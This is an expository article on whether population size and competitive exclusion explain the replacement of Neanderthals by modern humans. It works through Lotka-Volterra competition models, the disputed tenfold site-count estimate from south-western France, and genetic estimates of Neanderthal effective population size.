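# Numerical advantage and competitive exclusion in the replacement of Neanderthals

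## Neanderthals, modern humans and the idea of competitive exclusion

Neanderthals (*Homo neanderthalensis*) were humans who lived in Europe and western Asia, with outlying groups as far east as the Altai Mountains of Siberia, until they disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) evolved in Africa, from a lineage that split from the Neanderthal lineage at least half a million years ago. Those who settled Eurasia left Africa roughly 70,000 to 65,000 years ago, and within a few thousand years of spreading into Europe they were the only humans there.

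Researchers have attributed the disappearance of Neanderthals to climate, disease, differences in intelligence or technology, and bad luck. Other explanations are based on numbers. Modern humans may have been more numerous, kept arriving from a larger population elsewhere, or raised slightly more surviving children, and even a modest advantage may have been enough if it lasted. This reasoning comes from competitive exclusion, a standard result in ecology that two populations living on exactly the same resources cannot share a territory forever. Whether it applies to Neanderthals depends on fairly simple mathematics and on what archaeologists can establish about who lived where and when.

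### The two populations and their meeting

A skull fragment from Manot Cave in northern Israel puts modern humans on the eastern Mediterranean coast about 55,000 years ago, and ancient DNA dates the main period of interbreeding to roughly 50,500 to 43,500 years ago, according to In Touch with Science's *The eastern Mediterranean may hold clues to where humans and Neanderthals interbred* (2026). In *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023) compiled 1,544 dates and estimated when Neanderthal tools stopped and modern human tools began in each region of Europe they studied. The two overlapped for at least 4,800 years in the lower Danube basin, but in a quarter of the 16 regions, including Britain, Neanderthal tools stopped before modern human ones appeared. These figures are uncertain. In the Rhône basin, the central estimates give an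 overlap of about 9,500 years, but only about 2,400 when counting only dates from material that people had clearly handled, such as cut-marked bone or charcoal from hearths. The team also left out the earliest reported modern humans in western Europe, at sites such as Grotte Mandrin in France, because they are too old for radiocarbon dating to be effective.

Most of these dates are for stone tools, since human fossils are rare. Archaeologists sort the tools into traditions and then assign each tradition to a maker. In Europe, Neanderthals made the Mousterian tools, which include flakes struck from carefully prepared stone cores, but modern humans made similar tools in western Asia. Modern humans made the Aurignacian tools, which include blades, small bladelets and bone points. The Châtelperronian of France and northern Spain falls between these two traditions in time. Most archaeologists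 attribute it to Neanderthals because of fossils found with it, though some doubt the association. This doubt has only a limited effect on the broad chronology, since Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues found that their main results barely changed when they left out the Châtelperronian and the Uluzzian, a disputed tradition from southern Europe. A regional overlap in tools is still far from proof that the two populations were neighbours. At most of the sites in the study, a gap separates the Neanderthal layers from the modern human ones.

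Neanderthal and modern human populations are harder to count than to date, and "population size" can mean two different things. The census size is the number of individuals alive at one time. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and constant numbers, that would lose genetic diversity at the observed rate. An idealised population of N individuals loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its diversity each generation, so small populations lose it fast, and even a brief crash has a lasting effect. If a population stands at 1,000 for nine generations and at 100 for one, its average census size is 910, but its effective size over the period is about 526, the harmonic mean of those numbers. Unequal family sizes and mating between relatives usually lower the effective size further. A genetic estimate of a few thousand Neanderthals is therefore compatible with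 a much larger living population, and an effective size for one population is not directly comparable with a census size for the other.

### Growth towards a limit

A population with plenty of food and space grows in proportion to its own size. As it fills its surroundings, growth slows. The usual description of this is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of individuals, r is the growth rate per head when the land is empty, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the environment can support with a given way of life. For humans, the way of life matters because the same valley has a different carrying capacity for people who hunt only large game than for people who also trap hares and fish.

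In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Gause interpreted the term in brackets as the share of "still vacant places". He put five *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal, into a small tube of nutrient and counted the descendants daily. The fitted curve gave a carrying capacity of 375 and a potential growth rate of 2.309 per animal per day. On the first day the tube held about 20 animals, 94.5% of the places were vacant, and the population was growing by 44.5 a day. By the second day the population had reached 137 and was growing by 200 a day. On the fourth day it was 369, fewer than 2% of the places were vacant, and growth had fallen to about 14 a day, although each animal was as capable of dividing as before.

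### Two populations on the same resources

Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka extended this equation to a pair of competitors in the 1920s and 1930s. In the form that Badali and Zilman (2019), in *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion*, use, the Lotka–Volterra competition model is:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁[1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂[1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂]

The competition coefficient a₁₂ measures how much one member of population 2 slows the growth of population 1, compared with one of population 1's own members. It is zero if the two populations live on entirely different things. It is 1 if members of both populations slow that growth equally, which is expected when the populations have the same niche, the set of resources and conditions on which a population lives. It can exceed 1, as in Gause's example of a wasteful species, each of whose members eats or fouls enough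 to have supported several members of the other species.

Suppose that population 1 has filled the land and a few members of population 2 arrive. The newcomers face K₁ rivals, each of whom limits their growth as much as a₂₁ members of their own population would. If a₂₁K₁ is less than K₂, there is room for the newcomers to increase, but if it is more, they dwindle. The same test with the populations swapped shows whether population 1 can establish itself where population 2 is already at its limit. Each test has two possible results, which gives four outcomes in all. The table shows them for carrying capacities of 1,100 and 1,000.

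| Outcome | Condition | Example (a₁₂, a₂₁) | Final numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 wins | a₁₂K₂ < K₁ and a₂₁K₁ > K₂ | 1.0, 1.0 | 1,100 and 0 |
| Population 2 wins | a₁₂K₂ > K₁ and a₂₁K₁ < K₂ | 1.2, 0.8 | 0 and 1,000 |
| Stable coexistence | a₁₂K₂ < K₁ and a₂₁K₁ < K₂ | 0.8, 0.8 | about 833 and 333 |
| Starting numbers decide | a₁₂K₂ > K₁ and a₂₁K₁ > K₂ | 1.2, 1.2 | 1,100 and 0, or 0 and 1,000 |

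When both competition coefficients are 1, a 10% higher carrying capacity is enough for population 1 to replace population 2. Each individual of either population takes up one place in both carrying capacities. Once the combined total reaches 1,000, population 2 stops growing, but population 1 still has room for another 100. As population 1 grows, the total passes 1,000 and deaths in population 2 begin to exceed births. Population 1 fills the vacant places until population 2 is gone.

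Now lower both coefficients to 0.8, so that the two populations still compete hard but each has some food or ground that the other uses less. The numbers at which both stop changing are:

N₁ = (K₁ − a₁₂K₂)/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁) = (1,100 − 800)/0.36 ≈ 833

N₂ = (K₂ − a₂₁K₁)/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁) = (1,000 − 880)/0.36 ≈ 333

Population 2 ends up at a third of the size it would have reached alone, but it persists and would recover from a moderate setback. The 10% edge is the same as before, and only the overlap has changed. With equal coefficients, the population with the lower carrying capacity survives as long as the coefficient stays below K₂/K₁, which here is about 0.91. An edge of 1% would eliminate the rival only if the coefficient were above 0.99, while a two-to-one edge would do so above 0.5. A small advantage therefore leads to exclusion only where the niches overlap almost completely, and anyone who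 argues from one also needs to show that they did.

The equations leave out chance, which matters more as numbers fall. At a coefficient of 0.9, both populations still survive in the model, but population 2 would number about 53, and a couple of bad winters might wipe it out. Badali and Zilman added random births and deaths to a symmetrical version of the model. As long as the overlap was incomplete, the expected time until one population died out contained a term that rose exponentially with carrying capacity. With complete overlap that term vanished, and the time rose only as a power of carrying capacity. However, Solé, Maull and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthetic Ecosystems* that a population that would lose in a well-mixed setting may survive if individuals compete only with their near neighbours and do not move far.

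### The exclusion principle

Ecologists often call the case of complete overlap "Gause's principle". Gause wrote that two species in the same niche could not reach an equilibrium and that one must displace the other, but he credited the result to Volterra, Lotka and J. B. S. Haldane. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the biologist Hardin (1960) stated the idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He cited Miklos Udvardy's discovery that the naturalist Joseph Grinnell had stated it clearly as early as 1904, and proposed dropping personal names from the principle altogether.

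Hardin's principle holds that if two populations do not interbreed, occupy precisely the same niche and live in the same territory, and one multiplies at least slightly faster than the other, the slower one eventually disappears. Hardin illustrated this with a savings bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to what he holds. Eventually the depositor with the better rate has all the money. With interest paid yearly and equal deposits at the start, however, he would need about 47,000 years to own 99% of the funds, far longer than Neanderthals and modern humans coexisted in Europe. An advantage large enough to guarantee the eventual outcome may therefore still be too small to explain a replacement that took a few thousand years.

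Neanderthals and modern humans only partly meet Hardin's conditions, because they interbred. One early modern human from Peștera cu Oase, in Romania, had a Neanderthal ancestor four to six generations back. Gene flow from modern humans into Neanderthals is harder to find. ECOticias' *Max Planck scientists read DNA from 27 late Neanderthals* (2026) describes remains from Belgium and France with no sign of recent modern human ancestry, although both populations were in Europe at the time. Interbreeding allows a population to disappear by absorption, which the Lotka–Volterra equations have no term for.

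Competition with modern humans can hardly have removed Neanderthals from places that modern humans had not yet reached. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues found that regions where the two groups did not overlap had more variable plant productivity than other regions, and that it was 27% lower on average. They doubt that modern humans caused the Neanderthals' disappearance from those regions, but they do not rule out competitive exclusion elsewhere.

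The niche condition comes closest to holding. Both populations hunted animals of all sizes, and medium-sized herbivores (20 to 300 kg) probably supplied most of the meat. *Neanderthals and modern humans may have shared culture 59,000 years ago* (Maule, 2026) reports that modern humans who moved into a cave in Turkey after the Neanderthals hunted in the same way. Some archaeologists, however, argue that modern humans ate a wider range of foods. A wider diet would be an advantage because it raises the carrying capacity, but it would also mean that the niches were not identical. This might put a competition coefficient at 0.8, while the exclusion argument requires a value near 1. Butchered bones are not enough to determine which value is correct.

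The principle is also hard to test, as Hardin himself acknowledged. If one of two similar species dies out, the principle looks confirmed. If both survive, its defenders conclude that the niches must have differed in some way that nobody had noticed. Hardin accepted that no observation could test the principle in isolation, and compared it to Newton's first law, which physicists test only as part of a larger theory. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in *Science* the same year, saw little justification for the principle as usually formulated and warned that a trite maxim could lead people to neglect evidence. Savile (1960), in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, described arctic plants with extremely similar needs growing side by side, because the severity of the physical environment frequently overrode competition. People in Ice Age Europe lived very differently from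 arctic plants, but the objection has some force for the poorer and less stable regions. The disappearance of the Neanderthals therefore cannot itself serve as evidence that they were the weaker competitor, and evidence that modern humans had an advantage has to come from elsewhere.

### What "more numerous" can mean

Writers often say that modern humans had a numerical advantage over Neanderthals. This phrase covers three separate claims, which enter the equations at different points.

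One claim is that modern humans were more numerous at contact, which concerns the starting values of N₁ and N₂. In the Lotka–Volterra model, a head start changes the final result only if each population hampers the other more than it hampers itself. (Starting shares also matter when chance alone governs the outcome.) The claim also needs to specify a place. Africa may have held far more people than Europe, while the first modern humans to enter a particular valley may have been a few dozen among several hundred Neanderthals.

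Another claim is that modern humans became more numerous later, as in an often-cited estimate that population increased tenfold across the transition. The increase may reflect a higher carrying capacity, which could well have driven the replacement. It may equally be a result of the replacement, since modern humans would have had room to multiply once Neanderthals were gone. We can distinguish the two only if we know whether the increase began while Neanderthals were still present, and the dating errors are often as long as the period of overlap.

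The remaining claim is that modern humans had a higher growth rate. A small group with a higher rate can overtake a large one, so this could be true even if modern humans were outnumbered at every first meeting. But the growth rate r appears in none of the conditions in the table. It mostly affects how quickly the outcome is reached, and the species with the higher rate can still die out. When Gause grew *Paramecium caudatum* with its relative *P. aurelia*, *P. caudatum* died out, as shown in Macmillan's *Competition for a limiting resource*, a textbook figure based on his data. Yet Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* had the higher rate of increase under the conditions of their experiments. *P. aurelia*'s advantage was its resistance to waste products.

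Faster breeding becomes decisive if both populations also suffer losses unrelated to crowding, such as deaths from accidents, cold or disease. The confiscations in Hardin's bank are losses of this kind. If they remove a fraction d of each population every year, a population on its own levels off at K(1 − d/r) instead of K, where K is the number the land can support without these losses and r is the population's maximum growth rate. The faster-breeding population therefore levels off at a higher number on the same land. With K at 1,000 and losses of 1% a year, a population capable of growing at 3% a year levels off at about 667, and one capable of 2.5% at 600. If their niches coincide completely, the slower-breeding population disappears.

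## Site counts and the claim of a tenfold population increase

The estimate of a tenfold increase comes from a short paper in *Science*, *Tenfold Population Increase in Western Europe at the Neandertal–to–Modern Human Transition* (2011), by the Cambridge archaeologists Paul Mellars and Jennifer French. They compared the debris that each population left in one part of France and concluded that modern humans had been nine or ten times as numerous there as the Neanderthals before them. The University of Cambridge announced the same year that modern humans had entered the region in at least ten times the numbers of the Neanderthals living there. This is a stronger claim because it concerns how many people arrived, and the debris is weak evidence of that because it built up over several thousand years.

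### How three ratios became ten

The study area covers 75,000 square kilometres around the Dordogne, a limestone region full of caves and rock shelters. It has the largest concentration of Neanderthal and early modern human sites in Europe. Mellars and French took the sites from a database compiled by Pierre-Yves Demars and sorted them into periods by tool tradition. They counted 26 sites from the late Mousterian (55,000 to 44,000 years ago), 37 from the Châtelperronian (44,000 to 40,250 years ago) and 147 from the Aurignacian (40,250 to 35,000 years ago). They attributed the first two traditions to Neanderthals and the third to modern humans. The tenfold figure compares the Châtelperronian with the Aurignacian.

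More sites accumulate over a longer period even if the population stays the same, so the counts need correcting for time. On these dates, the Châtelperronian has 9.9 sites per 1,000 years and the Aurignacian has 28. The correction lowers the ratio from 4.0 to 2.8.

The second measure was the area of each site, on the assumption that larger groups spread over more ground. The third was the density of debris, which archaeologists call occupation intensity. To measure it, Mellars and French counted retouched stone tools, which have edges reworked to make scrapers, points and the like. They also estimated the amount of meat from the number of reindeer, horses, bison and other hoofed animals among the bones and the usual yield of a carcass. They divided both figures by the area excavated and by the length of the period. *Demography and the Palaeolithic archaeological record*, French's later review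 of the field, gives the averages for area, tools and meat.

| Measure | Châtelperronian | Aurignacian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 37 | 147 | 4.0 |
| Sites per 1,000 years | 9.9 | 28.0 | 2.8 |
| Mean site area (m²) | 64.7 | 243.8 | 3.8 |
| Retouched tools per m² per 1,000 years | 9.7 | 17.6 | 1.8 |
| Meat (kg) per m² per 1,000 years | 84.6 | 152.8 | 1.8 |

Tools and meat both measure intensity, so the calculation counts them only once. Mellars and French arrived at a nine- or tenfold increase by treating the growth in site area as roughly twofold (2.8 × 2 × 1.8 ≈ 10). With the mean areas in the table, the product would be about 19. The lower factor is safer because a few very large sites can greatly raise a mean. In *The demography of the Upper Palaeolithic hunter–gatherers of Southwestern France*, French (2015) later found a median of only 87 m² for Aurignacian caves and rock shelters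 in a study area about a third smaller.

### Whether the ratios should be multiplied

Multiplying the ratios has some justification. The number of sites, times the area of each, times the debris per square metre, gives the total debris in the region. If people always discarded things at the same rate, and everything they discarded survived, the amount discarded per year would be proportional to the population, however often people moved camp. But if each ratio is a separate estimate of the same population increase, the right step is to average them, which gives a little over two.

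The palaeodemographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel accepted multiplying the three measures. He remarked in *Modern Humans 10, Neandertals 1* (2011), a news report on the paper, that adding them instead would still put modern humans ahead by a factor of more than five. This is a weak check, because three ratios that showed no change would each equal one and so add up to three.

The correction for time is harder to defend. Calculating total debris per year requires one division by time, but Mellars and French divided twice, once for the number of sites and once for the density of debris. Dividing the density by the full length of a period assumes that people used every site throughout it. In that case, all the sites were in use at the same time, and their number needs no correction. If people used each site for only a short time, the number of sites needs correcting but the density does not. Either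 correction alone gives a ratio of about 14.

Dividing twice also makes the result very sensitive to the dates. The product falls from 10 to about 6 if the Aurignacian replaced the Châtelperronian 500 years earlier than Mellars and French assumed, and rises to 16 if it did so 500 years later. An error of that size is quite possible. When French and Christina Collins later compiled site counts for the region, they rounded the start of the Aurignacian to the nearest 500 years. They also warned in their *Online Supplementary Material for ‘Upper Palaeolithic population histories of Southwestern France’* that the first dates for a tradition are almost always too young.

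Dogandžić and McPherron (2013), in *Demography and the demise of Neandertals*, criticised the assumption that sites were available for occupation throughout a period. They called the attempt courageous but considered methods of this kind "rarely reliable". Mellars and French replied the same year and stood by the increase. On the arithmetic above, the assumption about site availability affects the size of the increase more than its direction, though this leaves open whether the debris reflects the number of people at all.

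### Movement, site use and survival

The most common alternative explanation is that people changed how they moved around. Erik Trinkaus, a palaeoanthropologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told AP in 2011 that archaeologists had long ago rejected estimates that pool sites and tools over millennia. He said a highly mobile group leaves far fewer recognisable sites than one that stays in one place for much of the year and lets its rubbish pile up. If Neanderthals moved more often than modern humans, a count of known sites would underestimate their numbers. Other archaeologists read high site counts as a sign of people who moved often and left traces in many places, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

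French has a reasonable answer to the simplest version of this objection. People who stay longer in each place should leave denser layers at fewer sites, whereas in south-western France both density and the number of sites rose. She also points out that several of the area estimates came from different layers of the same site. The Châtelperronian occupants used less of the floor although they had room to spread out, which suggests smaller groups.

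A change in how people used the sites is harder to rule out. Bachellerie, Bon and colleagues (2011), in *Archaeological Signatures of Hunting Activities*, compared stone tools from sites in and near the Pyrenees and found that Châtelperronian sites had more specialised uses than Aurignacian ones. If the same was true further north, some of the small, thin Châtelperronian layers may be from hunting stops, and the Aurignacian layers from camps where whole families lived. The later sites would then be larger and richer without any increase in population. Site size also depends on custom. James O'Connell, an anthropologist at the University of Utah, noted in *Modern Humans 10, Neandertals 1* that some Australian hunter-gatherers occupied sites about ten times the area of those of the San people of the Kalahari.

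Toolmaking habits also vary, and people who resharpen their tools, or make more of them from bone and antler, discard fewer stone ones. The animal bones are a check on this, and they increased by the same factor as the tools. This agreement is probably the best internal evidence for the result.

However, French's 2015 study gives reason to question the strength of this evidence. She applied the same three measures to 542 sites from the Aurignacian to the end of the Ice Age, 28,000 years when modern humans were the only people in the region. The measures often conflicted. In caves and rock shelters, tools were densest in the Solutrean, a tradition from around the coldest part of the Ice Age, and sparsest in the Azilian, at the end of the Ice Age, when meat was most plentiful. None of the differences between traditions in tool or meat density was statistically significant.

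The number of sites per 1,000 years also rose from 6 in the last phase of the Gravettian, the tradition after the Aurignacian, to 62 in the next phase. This tenfold increase involved no change of species, and French attributes it largely to the later phase being short, at only about 600 years. She asked in a footnote whether the 2011 figure was probably too high, or whether the lack of any comparable agreement in the later periods made the original result more striking. The first possibility seems more likely, because measures that conflict this often could agree at one boundary by luck.

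Erosion and old excavations add further error. Sites disappear over time, especially open-air ones, so older periods look emptier than they were. Erosion alone is unlikely to explain most of the difference between two neighbouring traditions, since caves protect their contents fairly well and the age gap is small. Old excavations may matter more. Archaeologists in the early 20th century concentrated on the richest caves, looked for distinctive tools to help them build a chronology, and often merged several layers into one. A thin Châtelperronian layer below a thick Aurignacian one would have been easy to miss. Many of these excavators also left no record of the area they dug. French could find a site size for only 238 of her 542 sites.

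### Who made the Châtelperronian

The comparison between species assumes that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian tools. The evidence is Neanderthal remains reported with such tools at only two sites, Saint-Césaire and the Grotte du Renne. Gravina, Bachellerie and colleagues (2018) re-examined Saint-Césaire in *No Reliable Evidence for a Neanderthal-Châtelperronian Association* and concluded that the association there is unreliable. *Stone tools in shifting sands*, a review of the tradition, reports that researchers have since identified a bone from a young modern human among the Châtelperronian finds at the Grotte du Renne. Neanderthal remains also come from that site, so it is still uncertain who made the tools.

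If modern humans made these tools, the tenfold ratio compares earlier modern humans with later ones, and the late Mousterian would be the right baseline for Neanderthals. Its 26 sites in 11,000 years average 2.4 per 1,000 years. The Aurignacian rate is 12 times as high, before adjusting for site area or debris.

The Mousterian count is also hard to reconcile with the original interpretation. Between the late Mousterian and the Châtelperronian, the number of sites per 1,000 years rose about fourfold, more than the 2.8-fold rise that followed. If site counts measure population and Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian, then Neanderthals became much more numerous shortly before they disappeared. Some of this rise may not be real, because late Mousterian sites are older and their tools may be harder to assign to a narrow period. But a similar bias could then explain part of the later rise.

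### Reindeer and the case for fewer people

The archaeologist Eugène Morin studied animal bones and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Mellars and French. In 2008 he argued from the finds at Saint-Césaire that the environment of western France became poorer at the start of the Aurignacian and could support fewer people. His later book chapter, *An Alternative Look at the Middle to Upper Paleolithic Transition*, extends the argument to 15 bone collections from the wider region. The Mousterian and Châtelperronian collections generally contain a mixture of reindeer, horse, bison and red deer. In the early Aurignacian ones, reindeer usually dominate, and bison and red deer are rare.

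Mellars had interpreted this shift as a deliberate choice by hunters who specialised in reindeer. Morin tested that idea with the remains of voles and other small mammals, which humans had not brought to the sites. At Saint-Césaire and at Roc de Combe, further south-east, the abundance of cold-adapted voles rose and fell with that of reindeer, which suggests that climate was the main cause of the shift.

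To link the number of animal species to the number of people, Morin compared 27 historical hunting groups from the North American Plains, Subarctic and Arctic. Population density tended to be higher where there were more mammal species (a rank correlation of 0.62). One reason may be that a varied supply of game is more dependable. Reindeer and caribou herds can fluctuate by a factor of up to about 200 within a few decades, and neighbouring herds often crash together. The anthropologist Ernest Burch thought that people who depended on caribou would face a major food crisis at least once every two or three generations. Morin inferred that the human population of France and Germany fell significantly in the early Aurignacian and became less stable.

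French objected that the 2008 version extrapolated from one site to a whole region, that inland North America may be a poor guide to a part of France close to the Atlantic, and that no independent evidence showed a fall in population. The larger set of bones mostly answers the first objection, but not the other two. Also, in Morin's own data, groups in cold, open country lived at higher densities than groups in forests and temperate grassland with a similar number of species. If the early Aurignacian landscape was colder and more open, that change could have offset some of the effect of losing species.

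Morin's evidence concerns the resources available, but carrying capacity also depends on how people live. Even as game declined, modern humans could have supported a larger population than Neanderthals had, if they used the land better by enough to outweigh the decline. Morin's work therefore makes a tenfold increase in population harder to accept, but it falls well short of demonstrating that the population fell.

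### How far the result extends beyond south-western France

Mellars and French chose the region because it is so well documented, and it may have been exceptional in other ways. Some evidence from elsewhere also suggests an increase. In the Swabian Jura of south-western Germany, Nicholas Conard and colleagues found much more debris in the early modern human layers than in the Neanderthal ones, though French notes that they did not adjust for how long each period lasted. Mary Stiner and colleagues found that people in Italy, Turkey and Israel came to rely less on tortoises, which are easy to catch but slow to recover from hunting, and more on hares and partridges. They took this as a sign of growing population density. Morin, by contrast, suggests that an abrupt break between the Neanderthal and modern human layers at German sites may reflect a sharp fall in numbers.

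In comments to AP, João Zilhão, an archaeologist at the University of Barcelona, objected that the techniques were outdated and that modern humans had assimilated Neanderthals instead of simply replacing them. A tenfold difference in numbers, if correct, would also help to explain assimilation, because a small population is easier to absorb than a large one.

Bocquet-Appel and colleagues (2005) estimated that about 4,400 people lived in Europe during the Aurignacian, with a range of roughly 1,700 to 28,000. They took a population density for the end of the Ice Age from recent hunter-gatherers, worked backwards using the change in the number of sites, and multiplied the result by the occupied area. In *Population dynamics and socio-spatial organization of the Aurignacian*, Schmidt and Zimmermann (2019) gave a lower estimate of 1,500 people for western and central Europe, with a range of 900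 to 3,800. The estimate of 1,500 averages about one person per 1,000 square kilometres across their study area of 1.5 million square kilometres. Most of the sites lay in 13 separate clusters. South-western France had the largest population, at 440 people, followed by northern Spain with 260 and Belgium with 210.

These figures cannot confirm the tenfold ratio, since they depend on the number and distribution of modern human sites and share many of the same biases. Estimates of the Neanderthal population may even be circular. Bocquet-Appel and Anna Degioanni (2013) proposed that 80 to 1,300 Neanderthals had lived in south-western France. They assumed the ratio from Mellars and French, so their result is about a tenth of the 2005 estimate for modern humans in the same area.

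Applying the tenfold ratio to the lower estimate of 440 modern humans gives an implausibly small population of 44 Neanderthals, or one or two bands, in the part of Europe with the most Neanderthal sites. A group that small would have struggled to survive for thousands of years unless it regularly exchanged members with groups elsewhere. Either the modern human estimate is too low or the ratio is too high. The genetic estimates cannot directly settle which, because they measure effective population size.

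### When the increase happened

The tenfold figure cannot establish whether modern humans became more numerous before the Neanderthals had gone. Mellars and French treated the Aurignacian as starting when the Châtelperronian ended. If Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian, nearly all the modern human sites in the comparison date from after the Neanderthals had left the region. The averages also cover 5,250 years, and a population growing at 0.5% a year increases tenfold in about 460 years. A few incoming bands could therefore have filled an empty region early in the Aurignacian and left much the same debris as a large invading population.

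Dividing the Aurignacian into phases only slightly narrows down when any increase in the number of sites happened. In French's 2015 study, the early phase (39,500 to 36,000 years ago) had 30 sites per 1,000 years and the late phase had 31. Any increase was therefore mostly in place during the early phase, but that phase lasted 3,500 years. Occupation may have become more intense later, since the early Aurignacian had the lowest median tool density of the four phases that French could compare, at 6.8 retouched tools per m² per 1,000 years, against 17.7 in the middle of the Gravettian. The differences were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence against a surge at first contact.

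The recent computer simulation in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* suggests a more complicated sequence. In it, modern humans spread quickly to the Atlantic coast of France and became more numerous there, but their density fell sharply when a severe cold phase began about 41,150 years ago, 900 years before the Aurignacian starts in Mellars and French's calculation. If the simulation is right, modern humans increased early, while Neanderthals may still have been present, then declined, and the Aurignacian sites mostly record a later recovery. But these densities are modelled, and no site count is precise enough to confirm them.

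On present evidence, the population increase is best documented after Neanderthals had disappeared from south-western France. The increase was probably real, since the number of sites, their size and the density of debris all rose, but the tenfold figure is very uncertain. Growth may have begun while Neanderthals were still there, particularly if modern humans made the Châtelperronian. The site counts are equally compatible with a small modern human population that grew after Neanderthals had gone.

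## Genetic estimates of how many Neanderthals there were

Researchers can estimate the size of the Neanderthal population from DNA instead of by counting sites. Most studies estimate an effective population size of a few thousand, for a species that ranged from western Europe to Siberia. Converting this into a number of living people involves a lot of guesswork, and estimating how many modern humans there were when the two populations met is just as hard.

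### How one genome gives a history of population size

A person inherits two copies of nearly all their DNA, one from each parent. The two copies of any short stretch descend from a single ancestral copy. In a randomly mating population of N individuals, each generation has 2N copies of the stretch, so the chance that two copies come from the same copy in the previous generation is 1/(2N). On average, their shared ancestral copy is therefore 2N generations back, which is about 4,000 generations for a population of 2,000 and 40,000 for a population of 20,000.

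Geneticists estimate this wait from mutations. Both lines collect them at a rate of μ per site per generation, so the two copies end up differing at a fraction H of their sites, known as the heterozygosity:

H = 2 × 2N × μ = 4Nμ

*Genetic Evidence for Geographic Structure within the Neanderthal Population* (Rogers 2024) uses a heterozygosity of 2 in 10,000, at the upper end of the measured range, and a mutation rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. These values give an effective size of about 3,600.

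One genome can also show how the effective population size changed over time. Parents shuffle their own two copies of the genome when they make eggs or sperm, so different stretches have different ancestors, and a single individual provides many thousands of separate waiting times. The more the two copies differ in a stretch, the longer ago their lines met. A method called PSMC estimates these ages along the genome, then calculates what share of the pairs of lines that were still separate met in each generation of a given period. If 1 pair in 5,000 met, the effective size at that time was 2,500. The method is unreliable for roughly the last 30,000 years before the individual died, because few lines meet in so short a time. For the latest Neanderthals, that includes the whole period of contact with modern humans in Europe.

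### From a few thousand to 15,000 and back

The first estimates came from mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. A study of five Neanderthals, described in Discover magazine, found about a third as much diversity as in living humans. Estimates from such small samples can be unreliable. According to *Deeply divergent archaic mitochondrial genome provides lower time boundary*, adding one unusual Neanderthal from Germany to a sample of 17 nearly doubled the estimated diversity.

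*The complete genome sequence of a Neanderthal from the Altai Mountains* (Prüfer, Racimo and colleagues, 2014) presented the first high-quality Neanderthal genome, from a woman whose remains were found in Denisova Cave in Siberia. It put the effective population size of Neanderthals at roughly 1,000 to 5,000, and other work gave 3,000 to 3,900.

In 2017 Alan Rogers, an anthropologist at the University of Utah, and two colleagues proposed a much higher figure of about 15,000. They argued that a genome from one inbred group reveals little about the whole species. They counted mutations shared among Africans, Europeans, Neanderthals and Denisovans (a related population in Asia), rather than comparing the two copies of the genome inside one individual. Europeans carry DNA from Neanderthals who lived far from the Altai, so the comparison covered more than one local group. The result pleased researchers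 who thought the earlier estimates too low for so many fossils and sites. In Quanta Magazine's *Genetics Spills Secrets From Neanderthals' Lost History* (2017), the geneticist Joshua Akey said it matched the archaeological record.

Fabrizio Mafessoni and Kay Prüfer objected that the analysis left out mutations found in only one of the sampled genomes, and that including them changed the results. Rogers and his colleagues accepted this, but replied that the corrected analysis put the Denisovan fossil's age at only 4,000 years, when it is tens of thousands of years old. Neither side's model fitted the data well.

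The Utah group resolved most of the dispute by lowering its own earlier estimate. Rogers, Harris and Achenbach (2020), in *Neanderthal-Denisovan ancestors interbred with a distantly related hominin*, included the missing mutations, more episodes of interbreeding and a second Neanderthal genome, from Vindija Cave in Croatia. They estimated an effective population size of about 16,000 between 737,000 and 455,000 years ago, but only about 3,400 afterwards. Without the Vindija genome, the later figure was about 11,000. The Neanderthals who interbred with the ancestors of Europeans were more like the Vindija woman than the Altai one, and the 2017 analysis had probably mistaken differences between two regional populations for diversity within one large population. The figure of 15,000 is therefore a poor guide to the size of the Neanderthal population that modern humans met.

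In 2024, a team led by Akey, who had welcomed the higher figure in 2017, lowered the estimate again. *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans* (Li, Comi and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 2.5% to 3.7% of the DNA in three Neanderthal genomes came from modern humans, through interbreeding long before the main spread into Europe. Where a Neanderthal had one modern human copy and one Neanderthal copy of a stretch of DNA, the two differed at far more sites than two Neanderthal copies would. This made the population look more diverse and therefore larger. Correcting for it reduced the estimated effective population size from about 3,400 to about 2,400, according to Princeton University's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*.

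### Small groups in a larger population

All these figures could still be compatible with a fairly large population, because the formula H = 4Nμ assumes that anyone can mate with anyone. In his 2024 paper, Rogers modelled Neanderthals as d separate groups, each with an effective size of N, that exchange migrants at a rate M. Groups also die out at a rate X, and people from one other group immediately take over the empty land. The expected heterozygosity within a group is then:

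H ≈ 4Nμ × (Md + X)/(M + X)

If groups never die out, X is zero and the formula reduces to 4(Nd)μ, so a single genome gives the correct total, Nd. If groups die out often, the fraction on the right falls towards 1, and the genome shows little more diversity than a single group would. Diversity is lost because a recolonised area soon holds as many people as before, but they all descend from one of the other groups. The table uses an effective size of 600 for each group, an average of 1.5 migrants into each group per generation, and a generation time of 29 years. Every row produces the same heterozygosity of 2 in 10,000.

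| Average time before a group dies out | Number of groups | Total effective size |
|---|---|---|
| Groups never die out | 6 | 3,600 |
| About 11,600 years | 11 | 6,600 |
| About 1,200 years | 55 | 33,000 |

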